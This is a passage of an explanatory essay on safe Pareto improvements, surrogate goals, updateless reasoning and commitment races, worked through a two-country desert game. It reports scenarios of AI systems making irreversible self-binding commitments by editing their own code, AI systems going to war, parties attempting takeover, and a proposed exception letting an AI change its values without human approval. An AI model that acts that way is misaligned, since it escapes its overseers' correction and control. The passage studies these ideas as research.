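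Surrogate goals, like the AI agent's concern about a rival burning money, might remove the need to verify hypothetical demands. DiGiovanni suggests giving an AI system such a goal and letting it handle the whole negotiation. The other side would then need to verify only that the system has the new goal, not how it would have bargained without it. However, surrogate goals arguably work only if a player adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments.

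## Commit before knowing who benefits

Timing matters for choosing between SPIs, as it does for surrogate goals. Once two parliaments know which SPI favours which country, each will push for the one that favours its own. They might avoid this dispute by agreeing on a rule before they find out. If they already know, each could still pick the SPI it would have agreed to beforehand. Such a parliament would be updateless, meaning that it acts on the policy it would have chosen before receiving its information. Most writing on updateless reasoning is not about SPIs, so applying it to the desert case extends it beyond what its authors had in mind.

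### Choosing a policy in advance

The standard example is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the player for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the player $10,000 only if it predicts the player would have handed over the $100 after heads. The player knows all this and sees the coin land heads.

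At that point, the player loses $100 by paying and gains nothing. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying had an expected value of ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950, while a policy of refusing had an expected value of zero. A player who could have made a binding promise before the toss would have promised to pay, and an updateless player pays even without having promised.

The amounts come from *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Wei Dai, 2009), which first described what people now call updateless decision theory. Dai treats an agent as a program that takes all its memories and observations as input and returns an output. Most agents would use the input to revise their probabilities and then do what is best in the situation they believe they are in. Dai's agent keeps its original probabilities, called its prior, and considers how its output would affect every possible world, including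 the one in which the coin landed tails and the predictor is working out what the agent would have done.

In a later version, the agent chooses a complete policy before looking at any input. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes this as choosing the policy *f* with the largest

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E),

where the sum runs over the possible histories E of the world, M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent follows *f*, and U(E) is the value of E to the agent. When the agent receives an input X, it returns *f*(X).

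Updateless agents can still learn. In another of Dai's examples, an agent predicts the colour of each ball drawn from an urn that starts with five red balls and five white ones. The best policy bases each prediction on the balls already drawn, as ordinary updating would. The two approaches lead to different choices only when what an agent would do in one situation affects what it gets in another.

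### Two rules for the desert

In one version of the Demand Game, an extra unarmed move lets Aliceland annex the desert peacefully after a clash. Suppose the parliaments know that one country will have this advantage, but not which. They are considering two rules:

- Rule E always uses the even SPI, which gains each country 4*p* on average, where *p* is the default probability of war.
- Rule F lets the country with the advantage annex the desert after a clash. That country gains 5*p*, and the other gains 3*p*.

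If each country is equally likely to have the advantage, rule F is worth ½ × 5*p* + ½ × 3*p* = 4*p* to each. Neither parliament has a favourite rule, so neither has a reason to hold out. They still need to name the same rule, but that is much easier when neither loses by giving way. They also don't have to compare their payoffs, because each parliament averages only its own gains.

If the parliaments choose rule F and Aliceland turns out to have the advantage, Bobbesia will wish they had chosen rule E. Bobbesia will then keep to the agreement only if a binding promise forces it to or if it is updateless. DiGiovanni treats a resolution to be updateless as a commitment in itself. The other country certainly has to be able to rely on that resolution as it would on a binding promise.

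The odds also have to be even. If both parliaments think that Aliceland will have the advantage with probability 0.9, rule F is worth 0.9 × 5*p* + 0.1 × 3*p* = 4.8*p* to Aliceland and 3.2*p* to Bobbesia. Aliceland then wants rule F and Bobbesia wants rule E, although neither knows yet who will benefit. More generally, a country that expects to have the advantage with probability *h* values rule F at (3 + 2*h*)*p*, so it prefers rule F when *h* is above ½.

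| Chance of an advantage for Aliceland, according to Aliceland | The same chance, according to Bobbesia | Value of rule F to Aliceland | Value of rule F to Bobbesia | Preferred rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4*p* | 4*p* | Neither has a favourite |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 4.8*p* | 3.2*p* | Aliceland F, Bobbesia E |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 4.2*p* | 3.2*p* | Aliceland F, Bobbesia E |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 4.8*p* | 4.8*p* | Both F |
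| 0.1 | 0.9 | 3.2*p* | 3.2*p* | Both E |

The countries disagree when both expect the same one to have the advantage, so sharing evidence could make agreement harder. Two parliaments that are each confident of having the advantage would both sign rule F. But if they shared their evidence first, they might both conclude that Aliceland is the likely winner and start arguing.

A country with no preference between the rules is also easy to exploit. Suppose Bobbesia considers the odds even and accepts whichever rule Aliceland names, but Aliceland secretly knows who has the advantage. Aliceland can name rule F when it has the advantage and rule E when it doesn't. It then gains 4.5*p* on average, and Bobbesia gains 3.5*p*. Bobbesia can prevent this by insisting on one rule in advance. Either rule will do, since each is worth 4*p* to Bobbesia.

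Updateless reasoning differs from impartiality, though the two are easy to confuse. Philosophers often illustrate impartiality by imagining people who choose rules behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will turn out to be. An updateless Aliceland sets aside what it has learned about its position, but it doesn't imagine that it might be Bobbesia. To be impartial, it would have to count Bobbesia's payoffs as though they might be its own, which requires a comparison between countries that the Demand Game doesn't allow. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai remarks that updateless decision theory merely assumes away indexical values, which depend on who or where the agent is. A government has such values if it wants the best for its own country, whichever country that is.

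### Whose odds?

Evidence can settle many disputes about probability, but it helps less when players have committed to act on the probabilities they held before seeing it. If their priors differ, they may choose incompatible policies and stick to them. Soto compares this to a clash between different ideas of fairness in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024).

The comparison fits the desert well, because which rule a parliament considers even-handed depends on the odds it assigns. Suppose Bobbesia thinks Aliceland will have the advantage with probability 0.9 and proposes a rule that corrects for this. If Aliceland has the advantage, it gains about 4.11*p* and Bobbesia gains 3.89*p*. If Bobbesia has the advantage, it gains 5*p* and Aliceland gains 3*p*. By Bobbesia's odds, the rule is worth an expected 4*p* to each country. But if Aliceland puts the probability at 0.6, it values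 the rule at only 3.67*p*. Each parliament can then accuse the other of bias, even though both have calculated correctly from their own odds.

It isn't clear that either prior could be the right one. In the comments on his 2023 post, Dai said it would be unsatisfying if the choice of prior were arbitrary. A commenter replied that the choice is subjective, because each prior does well in the worlds it treats as likely and no prior does best in every world. The commenter was developing a theory of learning agents that start by aiming for their best possible payoff and gradually lower their demands. How quickly they lower them may depend on their priors, and an agent that does so more slowly can end up with more. If parliaments chose SPIs this way, their priors could determine who gained 5*p*.

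Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) discusses the idea that an agent's prior could come from bargaining. Each hypothesis about the world would have a share in the decision, and the agent would balance them with something like Nash's bargaining rule. The resulting prior might not give a fair coin even odds. Two parliaments could try to settle on a common prior this way, but they would first have to agree on a bargaining rule, which updateless reasoning was meant to make unnecessary.

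### How far back to stand

Two parliaments with the same prior and evidence can still disagree about which moment to reason from. Suppose both thought they were equally likely to have the advantage until a survey suggested that Aliceland would probably have it, and the final details of the game then confirmed this.

| Moment they reason from | Chance of an advantage for Aliceland | Value of rule F to Aliceland | Value of rule F to Bobbesia |
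|---|---|---|---|
| Before the survey | 0.5 | 4*p* | 4*p* |
| After the survey | 0.9 | 4.8*p* | 3.2*p* |
| After the details are known | 1 | 5*p* | 3*p* |

Bobbesia wants both countries to reason as they would have before the survey, when nobody minded which rule they used and they could have agreed on rule E. Aliceland would rather take the survey into account. Both could call themselves updateless, since each would be ignoring something it now knows. Soto explains that there are endless theories between ignoring everything and ignoring nothing, which differ in the kinds of information an agent ignores. Soto thinks it unlikely that most superintelligent AI systems would converge on the same one.

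Going back as far as possible causes other problems. In one of Demski's examples, the predictor from counterfactual mugging returns every week to ask for another $100 because of the same coin toss. An updateless player pays forever, for the sake of a world it has long known does not exist. In another example, the player's prior gives a 50% chance to a world of lizards who reward agents for updating in the ordinary way. The player might then refuse to pay the mugger on Earth in order to qualify for the lizards' reward, even though the lizards do not exist. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about an unfamiliar world, but such a prior includes many possibilities as odd as the lizards.

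Once players know the game, they can calculate which SPIs exist and whom each one favours. To choose an SPI without that knowledge, they would have to set aside the results of their own reasoning as well as outside information. Soto illustrates this with a version of counterfactual mugging that replaces the coin with the trillionth digit of pi. Whether the digit is odd or even is already fixed, but a player who hasn't calculated it might still want to promise to pay.

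One commenter on Soto's post suggested drawing the line between observations, which an agent should ignore, and calculations, which it should use. This would never discourage an agent from thinking clearly. Soto replied that the distinction isn't sharp and that other agents might profit from disregarding it. For SPIs, the line is also in the wrong place, because it would let Aliceland calculate its advantage before choosing a rule.

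"Open-minded" versions of updatelessness let an agent revise its prior in some circumstances. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) considers agents that discover a possibility they had never thought of. Such an agent asks what prior it should have had if it had known about the possibility from the start, then follows the policy that is best under that prior. Demski's broader proposal would also let agents revise their priors as they learn more about which prior they ought to have.

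Macé, Clifton and Kollin show how others can exploit an open-minded agent. Alice is playing Chicken against an opponent who can predict what she will do. She gets −10 if both dare, −1 if only she swerves and 0 if only her opponent swerves. If she is sure to dare, a sensible opponent will swerve. Then Alice sees her opponent dare, and it occurs to her that some opponents might be crazy and dare regardless. If she now thinks she should have given crazy opponents a probability *c* from the start, always daring is worth −10*c*, and swerving when the opponent dares is worth −1. She should therefore swerve if *c* is above 1/10. But a sensible opponent who foresees this will dare in order to make her think of crazy opponents. An agent can't always avoid such exploitation and also follow the policy that is best under its revised prior. Macé, Clifton and Kollin would rather accept the risk of exploitation.

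An open-minded Bobbesia would have a similar weakness. If it learned of a geological possibility it had overlooked, and concluded that the odds had favoured Aliceland all along, it would be right to reconsider rule F. But if Aliceland wanted rule F, it could tell Bobbesia only about the overlooked possibilities that made Bobbesia look likely to have the advantage.

### Racing to commit

If the parliaments can't agree on a moment to reason from, each has a reason to bind itself before the other does. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes this danger for agents that care only about the future consequences of their actions. Such agents give in to credible threats and make threats whenever they expect the other side to give in. In Chicken, the first driver to throw the steering wheel out of the window wins, and if both do it at once, they crash. An agent wins the race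 if it commits before learning about the other's commitment and the other learns about its commitment in time to give way, regardless of which committed earlier by the clock. Kokotajlo compares going updateless to making many commitments at once.

Suppose the survey is out and both parliaments put Aliceland's chance at 0.9. If Aliceland binds itself to rule F, Bobbesia can only choose between 3.2*p* and nothing. If Bobbesia binds itself to rule E, Aliceland can only choose between 4*p* and nothing. If both bind themselves without knowing what the other has done, they are left with the default. Aliceland should therefore insist on rule F only if it thinks Bobbesia is more than 5/6 likely to give way, and Bobbesia should insist on rule E only if it thinks Aliceland is more than 4/5 likely to give way. Both may be that confident, although at most one of them can be right to be.

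If the parliaments lose this race, they miss out only on the gain from an SPI. The outcome is much worse in Kokotajlo's own example, where two AI systems each resolve to resist and punish bullies. One counts any demand for more than Nash's rule would give as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. When they meet years later, they go to war. Players who tied punishments to their choice of SPI would run the same risk, and the result would no longer be safe.

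Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may not be wise enough to foresee this when they commit, because the race rewards them for committing before they have thought things through. One objection is that people rarely carry out devastating threats. Kokotajlo answers that people can't bind themselves for life on a whim, whereas an AI system might do so by changing its code. After learning about updatelessness, Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad that this hadn't been a real commitment.

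Making a commitment conditional doesn't necessarily help. Two AI systems that each demand 60% of a resource could promise to back down if their demands turn out to be incompatible. But as DiGiovanni points out, each may prefer to commit unconditionally, because the other could read a conditional promise and demand even more.

Soto sees the race as one case of a general trade-off. A player who responds to what the other does can avoid a crash but is easier to manipulate. Even thinking about the other player can be risky, because the player may find a reason to give way. Yudkowsky objected in a comment that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, since it can always respond as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but replied that the earlier self still has to use its prior to decide which information should affect which actions, and a different prior would lead to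 a different decision.

Another commenter proposed, in effect, that Bobbesia refuse at random. If Aliceland bound itself to rule F, Bobbesia would accept just under 5 times in 6, so Aliceland would gain slightly less than the 4*p* it could have had under rule E. This deters Aliceland from choosing F if it considers Bobbesia's policy before committing. Soto doubted that the other side would adapt this way, since it might instead punish any idea of fairness too far from its own.

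Greater intelligence may not solve the problem either. Soto compares it to playing Go against a copy of oneself, which gets no easier as one improves. Smarter agents can find better ways to coordinate, but also better ways to get a little more for themselves. The forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, argued that agents need only avoid simulating each other until they have committed. Within a week, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still thought the proposal might stop a small overlap between two demands from escalating into disaster, much as an SPI does.

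Soto's post also mentions SPIs once. Soto suggests that if developers saw a young AI system about to make a naive commitment, they could teach it things that are almost certainly safe to know, such as SPIs. The posts by Kokotajlo, by Demski, and by Macé, Clifton and Kollin don't discuss SPIs.

The parliaments' safest early commitment is probably rule E, with a clause that lets them switch to any SPI both prefer. They don't need to agree on who is likely to have the advantage, because rule E gains each of them 4*p* either way. The clause limits the harm if they later discover a better SPI. But they have to sign before the odds shift, because once both expect Aliceland to have the advantage, Aliceland would give up 0.8*p* by choosing rule E over rule F.

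### Looking behind the commitment

If the parliaments miss that moment, they might still be able to examine each other's reasons. Theorem 3 assumes that players commit simultaneously and independently, and DiGiovanni wants to extend the analysis beyond this assumption. Speculatively, advanced AI systems could make their commitments depend on both the other side's commitment and the beliefs and decision theory behind it.

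This could help with the choice between rules E and F. Bobbesia might accept rule F if Aliceland had chosen it at even odds, but refuse it if Aliceland had chosen it after seeing the survey. Aliceland would then gain nothing by waiting for good news before it committed. But it might try to acquire whatever beliefs Bobbesia rewards, or check that an AI system that had never seen the survey would choose rule F and then delegate the decision to it. Bobbesia would therefore need to know both what Aliceland believed and how it came to believe it. The agenda lists this kind of commitment as a research topic but reports no results on it.

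Agents may also have no reason to change how they make such decisions. DiGiovanni, citing work on decision theory by Cooper and colleagues, says that attitudes to decision theory aren't self-correcting. If Aliceland reasons from its position after the survey, it calculates that doing so is worth an extra 0.8*p* if it gets its way, so it sees no reason to reconsider.

One of the open problems in Dai's 2023 post supports this. Suppose most of a population is updateless and a few members consider only what their actions cause. Random pairs play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, and nobody can tell which type their partner is. The updateless players cooperate because most of their partners reason as they do. The others defect and do better, so they don't necessarily want to become updateless. An Aliceland that gains 4.5*p* from an accommodating Bobbesia is in the same position as these defectors.

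DiGiovanni therefore asks whether future AI systems' incentives to use SPIs might depend on the attitudes of people and earlier systems, even if nobody deliberately locks those attitudes in. If so, developers could affect whether two AI systems later agree on an SPI, and could do so long before either knows it will have to choose one.

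## Keep the choice from raising the original demands

Two parliaments that can't agree on an SPI seem to lose nothing by trying, because if they name different SPIs, they fall back on the default they would have had anyway. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that failing to agree may therefore do less damage here than in the original contest. In a later forum discussion, Oesterheld granted that choosing an SPI can be as hard as choosing an equilibrium of the original game, but added that in some games, every SPI that can't be safely improved further makes the worst outcome far better for a player, no matter which player prefers that SPI.

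This defence works only if the default stays what it would have been if nobody had thought of SPIs, and neither parliament binds itself so firmly to one SPI that it blocks a later agreement on another.

The defence also compares an SPI only with the default. An SPI is at least as good for every player as the original instructions, but it may be worse than other instructions the players could have given. Oesterheld has described this gap, and DiGiovanni restates it formally in an appendix to the April 2026 agenda. If Bobbesia's commission would have yielded to any firm demand, Aliceland could have got 2 by ordering its commission to demand the desert. Under an SPI that leaves the decision to the commissions, Aliceland might get only 1.

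### Cheaper conflict, higher demands

Economists call it moral hazard when protection against a loss makes people take more risks. The agenda applies the term to SPIs. An SPI need not change anyone's demands directly, but a party that expects one may start with higher demands because it thinks a clash will be harmless.

*Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) works out a related effect for threats. A threatener can inflict a loss *T* on a target while losing *C* itself, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how credible the threat is. If the target pays *R* to be left alone, it gains α*T* − *R* compared with no deal, and the threatener gains α*C* + *R*. Nash's bargaining rule picks the payment that maximizes the product of these gains, which is *R* = α(*T* − *C*)/2. With *T* = 100 and α = 0.5, the target pays 20 if *C* = 20, but 22.5 if *C* = 10. So adopting a surrogate goal worsens the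 target's bargaining position if the threatener would lose less by carrying out a threat against the new goal than against the old one.

DiGiovanni describes a way to limit the rise in demands. The target should be as likely to give in to a new threat as to an ordinary threat that is very slightly worse for the threatener. The threatener then has a reason to switch to the new threat but almost no reason to demand more.

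In an example from an early critic of SPIs, the target of the threat is the one who takes advantage. Bandits ambush a merchant's caravan and demand some of the goods. Under the SPI, the bandits come unarmed, and the merchant is supposed to respond as if they were armed. The table gives the merchant's payoff first.

| Merchant's orders to the caravan | Bandits refuse the SPI | Bandits accept the SPI |
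|---|---|---|
| Give in | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Resist | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

Whatever the merchant orders, both sides do better with the SPI. But once the bandits accept it, the merchant gets 9 by ordering the caravan to resist and only 4 by giving in. In the game's only equilibrium, the bandits accept the SPI, the caravan resists, and the bandits get −1 instead of the 3 they would have got without SPIs. If the bandits can show in advance that they will refuse the SPI, they keep their 3, because the merchant then prefers to give in.

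Few people will mind if bandits lose out, but the critic also considers rangers who charge for protecting the road from monsters. If the rangers can farm instead and the merchant can close the route, the only equilibrium is for both to withdraw. The merchant then gets 0 and the rangers get 1, although each could have had 3.

If SPIs are common and many merchants compete, merchants whose caravans happen to resist will earn more, so resistant caravans will spread even if nobody decides to bargain harder.

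### When trying makes both countries worse off

The same thing can happen in the desert example. Suppose only the two lopsided SPIs are available and the parliaments name them at random, so they agree 47% of the time. Each parliament has to appoint its commission before it knows whether they will agree. If they agree, a clash is worth 1 to each country on average, since either may be the one that annexes the desert. If they don't, a clash means war and is worth −3. A clash is worth about −1.1 on average, rather than −3, so each parliament has a reason to appoint a bolder commission.

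If the other commission demands with probability *d*, a demand is worth −1.125*d* + 2(1 − *d*) and restraint is worth 1 − *d*. The two are equal when *d* is 8/17, so in the new symmetric equilibrium each commission demands almost half the time instead of a quarter.

| Probability that each commission demands | Probability of a clash | Average payoff if no SPI is agreed | Average payoff if an SPI is agreed | Overall average |
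|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 0.75 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 0.34 | 12% | 0.53 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.47 | 22% | 0.11 | 1 | 0.53 |

Bolder commissions do no harm when the parliaments agree on an SPI, because every peaceful outcome is worth 2 in total. When the parliaments don't agree, they are left with two bold commissions and no protection from war. With the original commissions, trying to agree on an SPI raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 0.87. With the bolder ones, the average falls to 0.53, so both countries would do better if SPIs weren't available.

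A higher chance of agreement doesn't necessarily help, because the parliaments respond with still bolder commissions. If the chance is 75%, both commissions always demand, and each country gets 0 on average. The countries do better than the default only if the chance of agreement is above 15/16.

These figures hold if the countries play the symmetric equilibrium and the parliaments can't change their commissions after negotiations over SPIs fail. Commissions that set their demands only after seeing the final instructions would go back to demanding a quarter of the time.

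### Participation independence and foreknowledge independence

A party may therefore want to know how the other side sets its demands before it signs anything. DiGiovanni proposes two conditions that it might impose, and calls it an open question which of them parties would use:

- **Participation independence:** an agent's demands are the same as they would be if the other party had refused the SPI.
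- **Foreknowledge independence:** an agent's demands are the same as if it had known, before setting them, that the other party would refuse the SPI.

An agent can meet the first condition but violate the second. In the agenda's example, an agent demands 60% of the pie whether or not the other party takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known that the other party would refuse. Likewise, the bold commissions demand with probability 8/17 whether or not anyone signs, but their parliaments would have chosen more cautious ones if they had known that there would be no SPI.

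The agenda's appendix states the conditions formally. Let **p** be the programs the players apply the SPI to, **f**(**p**) the programs the SPI turns them into, and *d* the demands a program makes. Both conditions require that *d*(**f**(**p**)ᵢ) = *d*(pᵢ) for every player *i*, so the SPI itself doesn't change demands. Participation independence also requires that pᵢ is the program player *i* would have chosen if every other player *j* had used pⱼ instead of **f**(**p**)ⱼ. Foreknowledge independence instead requires that pᵢ is the program *i* would have chosen if *i* had *believed* the others would use pⱼ. DiGiovanni calls these working definitions and isn't confident of keeping them.

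In the model of DiGiovanni and colleagues, players choose their programs independently, so neither can base their choice on the other's. Participation independence then holds automatically, as long as renegotiation leaves the demands unchanged. Foreknowledge independence does not hold automatically, because players can still raise their demands if they expect the other side to renegotiate.

Under participation independence, a party faces the same demands whether or not it signs, so signing can't weaken its bargaining position. In that model, this condition and the assumptions about beliefs are enough to make each player willing to use the SPI.

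Foreknowledge independence matters when the parties don't reach an agreement. An agent that satisfies it is no more likely to clash with someone who refuses SPIs than it would have been without them. The "nothing to lose" argument depends on this, because parliaments that name incompatible SPIs end up where they would be if one of them had refused. Participation independence allows both commissions to demand with probability 8/17, but foreknowledge independence on both sides keeps the probability at 1/4, so the parliaments can safely try to agree.

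Both definitions concern a single SPI, which leaves a loophole when there are several. Aliceland could set its demands as if it knew Bobbesia would refuse the even SPI, while counting on Bobbesia to accept a lopsided one. To make a failure to agree harmless, each parliament would have to set its demands as if it knew the two would not agree on any SPI.

### Whether anyone can keep the second promise

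Researchers disagree about how much foreknowledge independence matters. DiGiovanni finds the precise argument for it less clear than the argument for participation independence, but reports that some researchers consider foreknowledge independence important. A party deciding whether to sign may care only about how signing changes the demands it faces, and participation independence is enough to address that concern. The agenda leaves for further work whether foreknowledge independence, the stronger condition, is necessary, and traces the idea to earlier writing by Kovarik, Oesterheld and Baumann.

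It is also unclear how anyone would carry it out. In the discussion of the caravan, a commenter argued that the merchant should commit to resisting only as often as if all bandits were armed, and that bandits should accept nothing less. The critic agreed that this would work, but could only see how to make the weaker promise of treating unarmed and armed demands alike. A merchant can keep that promise and still resist both. The stronger promise depends on what the merchant would have done in a world without SPIs, and that world's history might have been so different that nobody can say.

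Oesterheld thought this objection was sound but less damaging than it seemed. The problem is serious for someone who plans to rely on surrogate goals in 20 years and makes many decisions differently in the meantime. It is smaller when the SPI covers one isolated dispute. For example, two people could each send a lawyer to negotiate, under a contract that pays the lawyer according to the payoffs in the modified game. The lawyers would know that a clash was harmless to their clients, but they would still lose money if one happened, so they would have no reason to take more risks. A client could still hire a more aggressive lawyer than usual, although Oesterheld doubted that clients can easily tell who is aggressive.

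The order of decisions matters for a similar reason. If an AI system adopts a surrogate goal first, it sets its demands knowing that it will suffer if someone carries out a threat against that goal. If it sets its demands first, it can be reckless because it expects the threats to fall on something it doesn't yet care about. So if foreknowledge independence is necessary, it is more likely that surrogate goals work only if the system adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments.

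### Holding out for one SPI

Even if the demands stay the same, a failed attempt does lasting harm when it prevents the parliaments from trying again. Suppose Aliceland expects Bobbesia to give way, so it permanently binds itself to accept only the SPI under which it annexes the desert after a clash. If Bobbesia has bound itself to its own favourite in the same way, they are stuck with the risk of war. They can't use an even SPI that someone discovers later, although both would prefer it to the default.

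The agenda discusses commitments that rule out SPIs altogether. In its example, a developer tries to keep an AI system under control by forbidding it to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then wiped out humanity, nobody could approve a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't consult any humans.

A vow to accept only one SPI has the same effect against a counterpart that rejects that SPI, so a parliament would be wise to leave room for other SPIs. But as in any commitment race, the other parliament can see this exception and hold out for the SPI it prefers. Waiting is also risky, because a conflict may break out before the parties have adopted any SPI. The agenda acknowledges that efforts to prevent hasty commitments could have large unwanted effects. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether AI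 models endorse irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, including when a user asks for such a commitment. DiGiovanni reports, from informal experience, that current models mostly reason poorly about SPIs.

### An SPI for the choice of SPI

The contest over SPIs is itself a game, so the parliaments could try to apply an SPI to it. They would agree on a backup SPI to use if they name different ones, but still choose which to name as if a mismatch gained them nothing. Each would want its own favourite as the backup, though, so they might need another backup for that disagreement.

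The table shows what this could achieve in the desert with the two lopsided SPIs. As before, *p* is the default probability of war. In each round, the parliaments name SPIs at random. If both name the same SPI, they adopt it. Otherwise they go on to the next round, or keep the default if that was the last one.

| Number of rounds | Each country's average gain if every round goes like the first | Average gain if the parliaments take later rounds into account |
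|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.88*p* | 1.88*p* |
| 2 | 2.87*p* | 2.70*p* |
| 3 | 3.40*p* | 2.97*p* |
| 4 | 3.68*p* | Just under 3*p* |
| Unlimited | 4*p* | 3*p* |

In the middle column, the parliaments have a 53% chance of failing to match in each round. Each extra round is therefore about half as likely to matter as the one before, and the loss from disagreement shrinks towards zero as rounds are added.

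The last column shows moral hazard again. A parliament that expects another chance has less to fear from a mismatch, so it names its own favourite more often. With four rounds, the parliaments fail to match in the first round 97% of the time. However many rounds they add, neither gains more than 3*p* on average, which it could have had by giving way at the start. If a mismatch were worth more than that, neither parliament would ever give way.

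The set method of DiGiovanni and colleagues is the closest published counterpart. A player can add the method's projection to a program that already renegotiates, so it also reduces the loss when players fail to agree on an SPI. According to the agenda, such programs "can partially resolve" the selection problem. They guarantee only the PMM, which in the desert without invasions is also worth 3*p* to each country, and Proposition 5 shows that repeated rounds may guarantee almost nothing beyond that. The idea that each round roughly halves what is at stake is only a suggestion, and it depends on the parliaments ignoring later rounds.

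### Fairness and the willingness to take part

The agenda lists three risks that could make a party unwilling to use an SPI, even though everyone would gain if all of them used it. First, the other side might take part and bargain harder, which participation independence is meant to prevent. Second, the other side might refuse to take part and bargain harder against anyone who is willing to. The agenda relies on assumptions about beliefs to address this risk. Third, the parties might insist on different SPIs, which is the selection problem. The Center on Long-Term Risk's summary of another 2026 post lists the obstacles as the incentive to make higher demands, signalling aggressiveness, and SPI selection. A party could refuse even an SPI it likes if it hopes to seem tough and get a better offer next time.

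These risks make each other worse. The bold commissions in the desert cause harm only when the parliaments fail to agree on an SPI, and that failure would not harm the parliaments if the commissions had stayed cautious.

The agenda nevertheless lists as a strength of SPIs that agents don't have to agree on what is fair. A footnote to this claim refers to the selection problem. The claim is compatible with that problem if it is about the original dispute. In another of the agenda's examples, two parties negotiate over the values of a successor AI system. One demands a 50% share, and the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. They could agree that, if their demands clash, both will attempt a takeover without the doomsday device. Both keep their original demands, and neither has to accept the other's view of fairness.

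The selection problem arises when there are several substitutes for the doomsday device. The stronger party may prefer a contest of strength, while the weaker one would rather draw lots. They don't need a shared theory of fairness to settle on a substitute, since a focal point or some overlap between the outcomes each finds acceptable would be enough.

One commenter on the agenda thought smart agents would solve the fairness problem without SPIs by refusing unfair demands at random. DiGiovanni replied that the other side may already have committed to its demand because it expected a different policy. If both sides had adopted an SPI, it could still make the resulting clash less harmful.

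So the agenda's claim is most convincing for the part of the gain that the set method secures. If that method's assumptions hold, each country in the desert can count on 3*p* without agreeing on what is fair. An efficient SPI is worth 8*p* to the two countries together, so they have 2*p* left to argue over.
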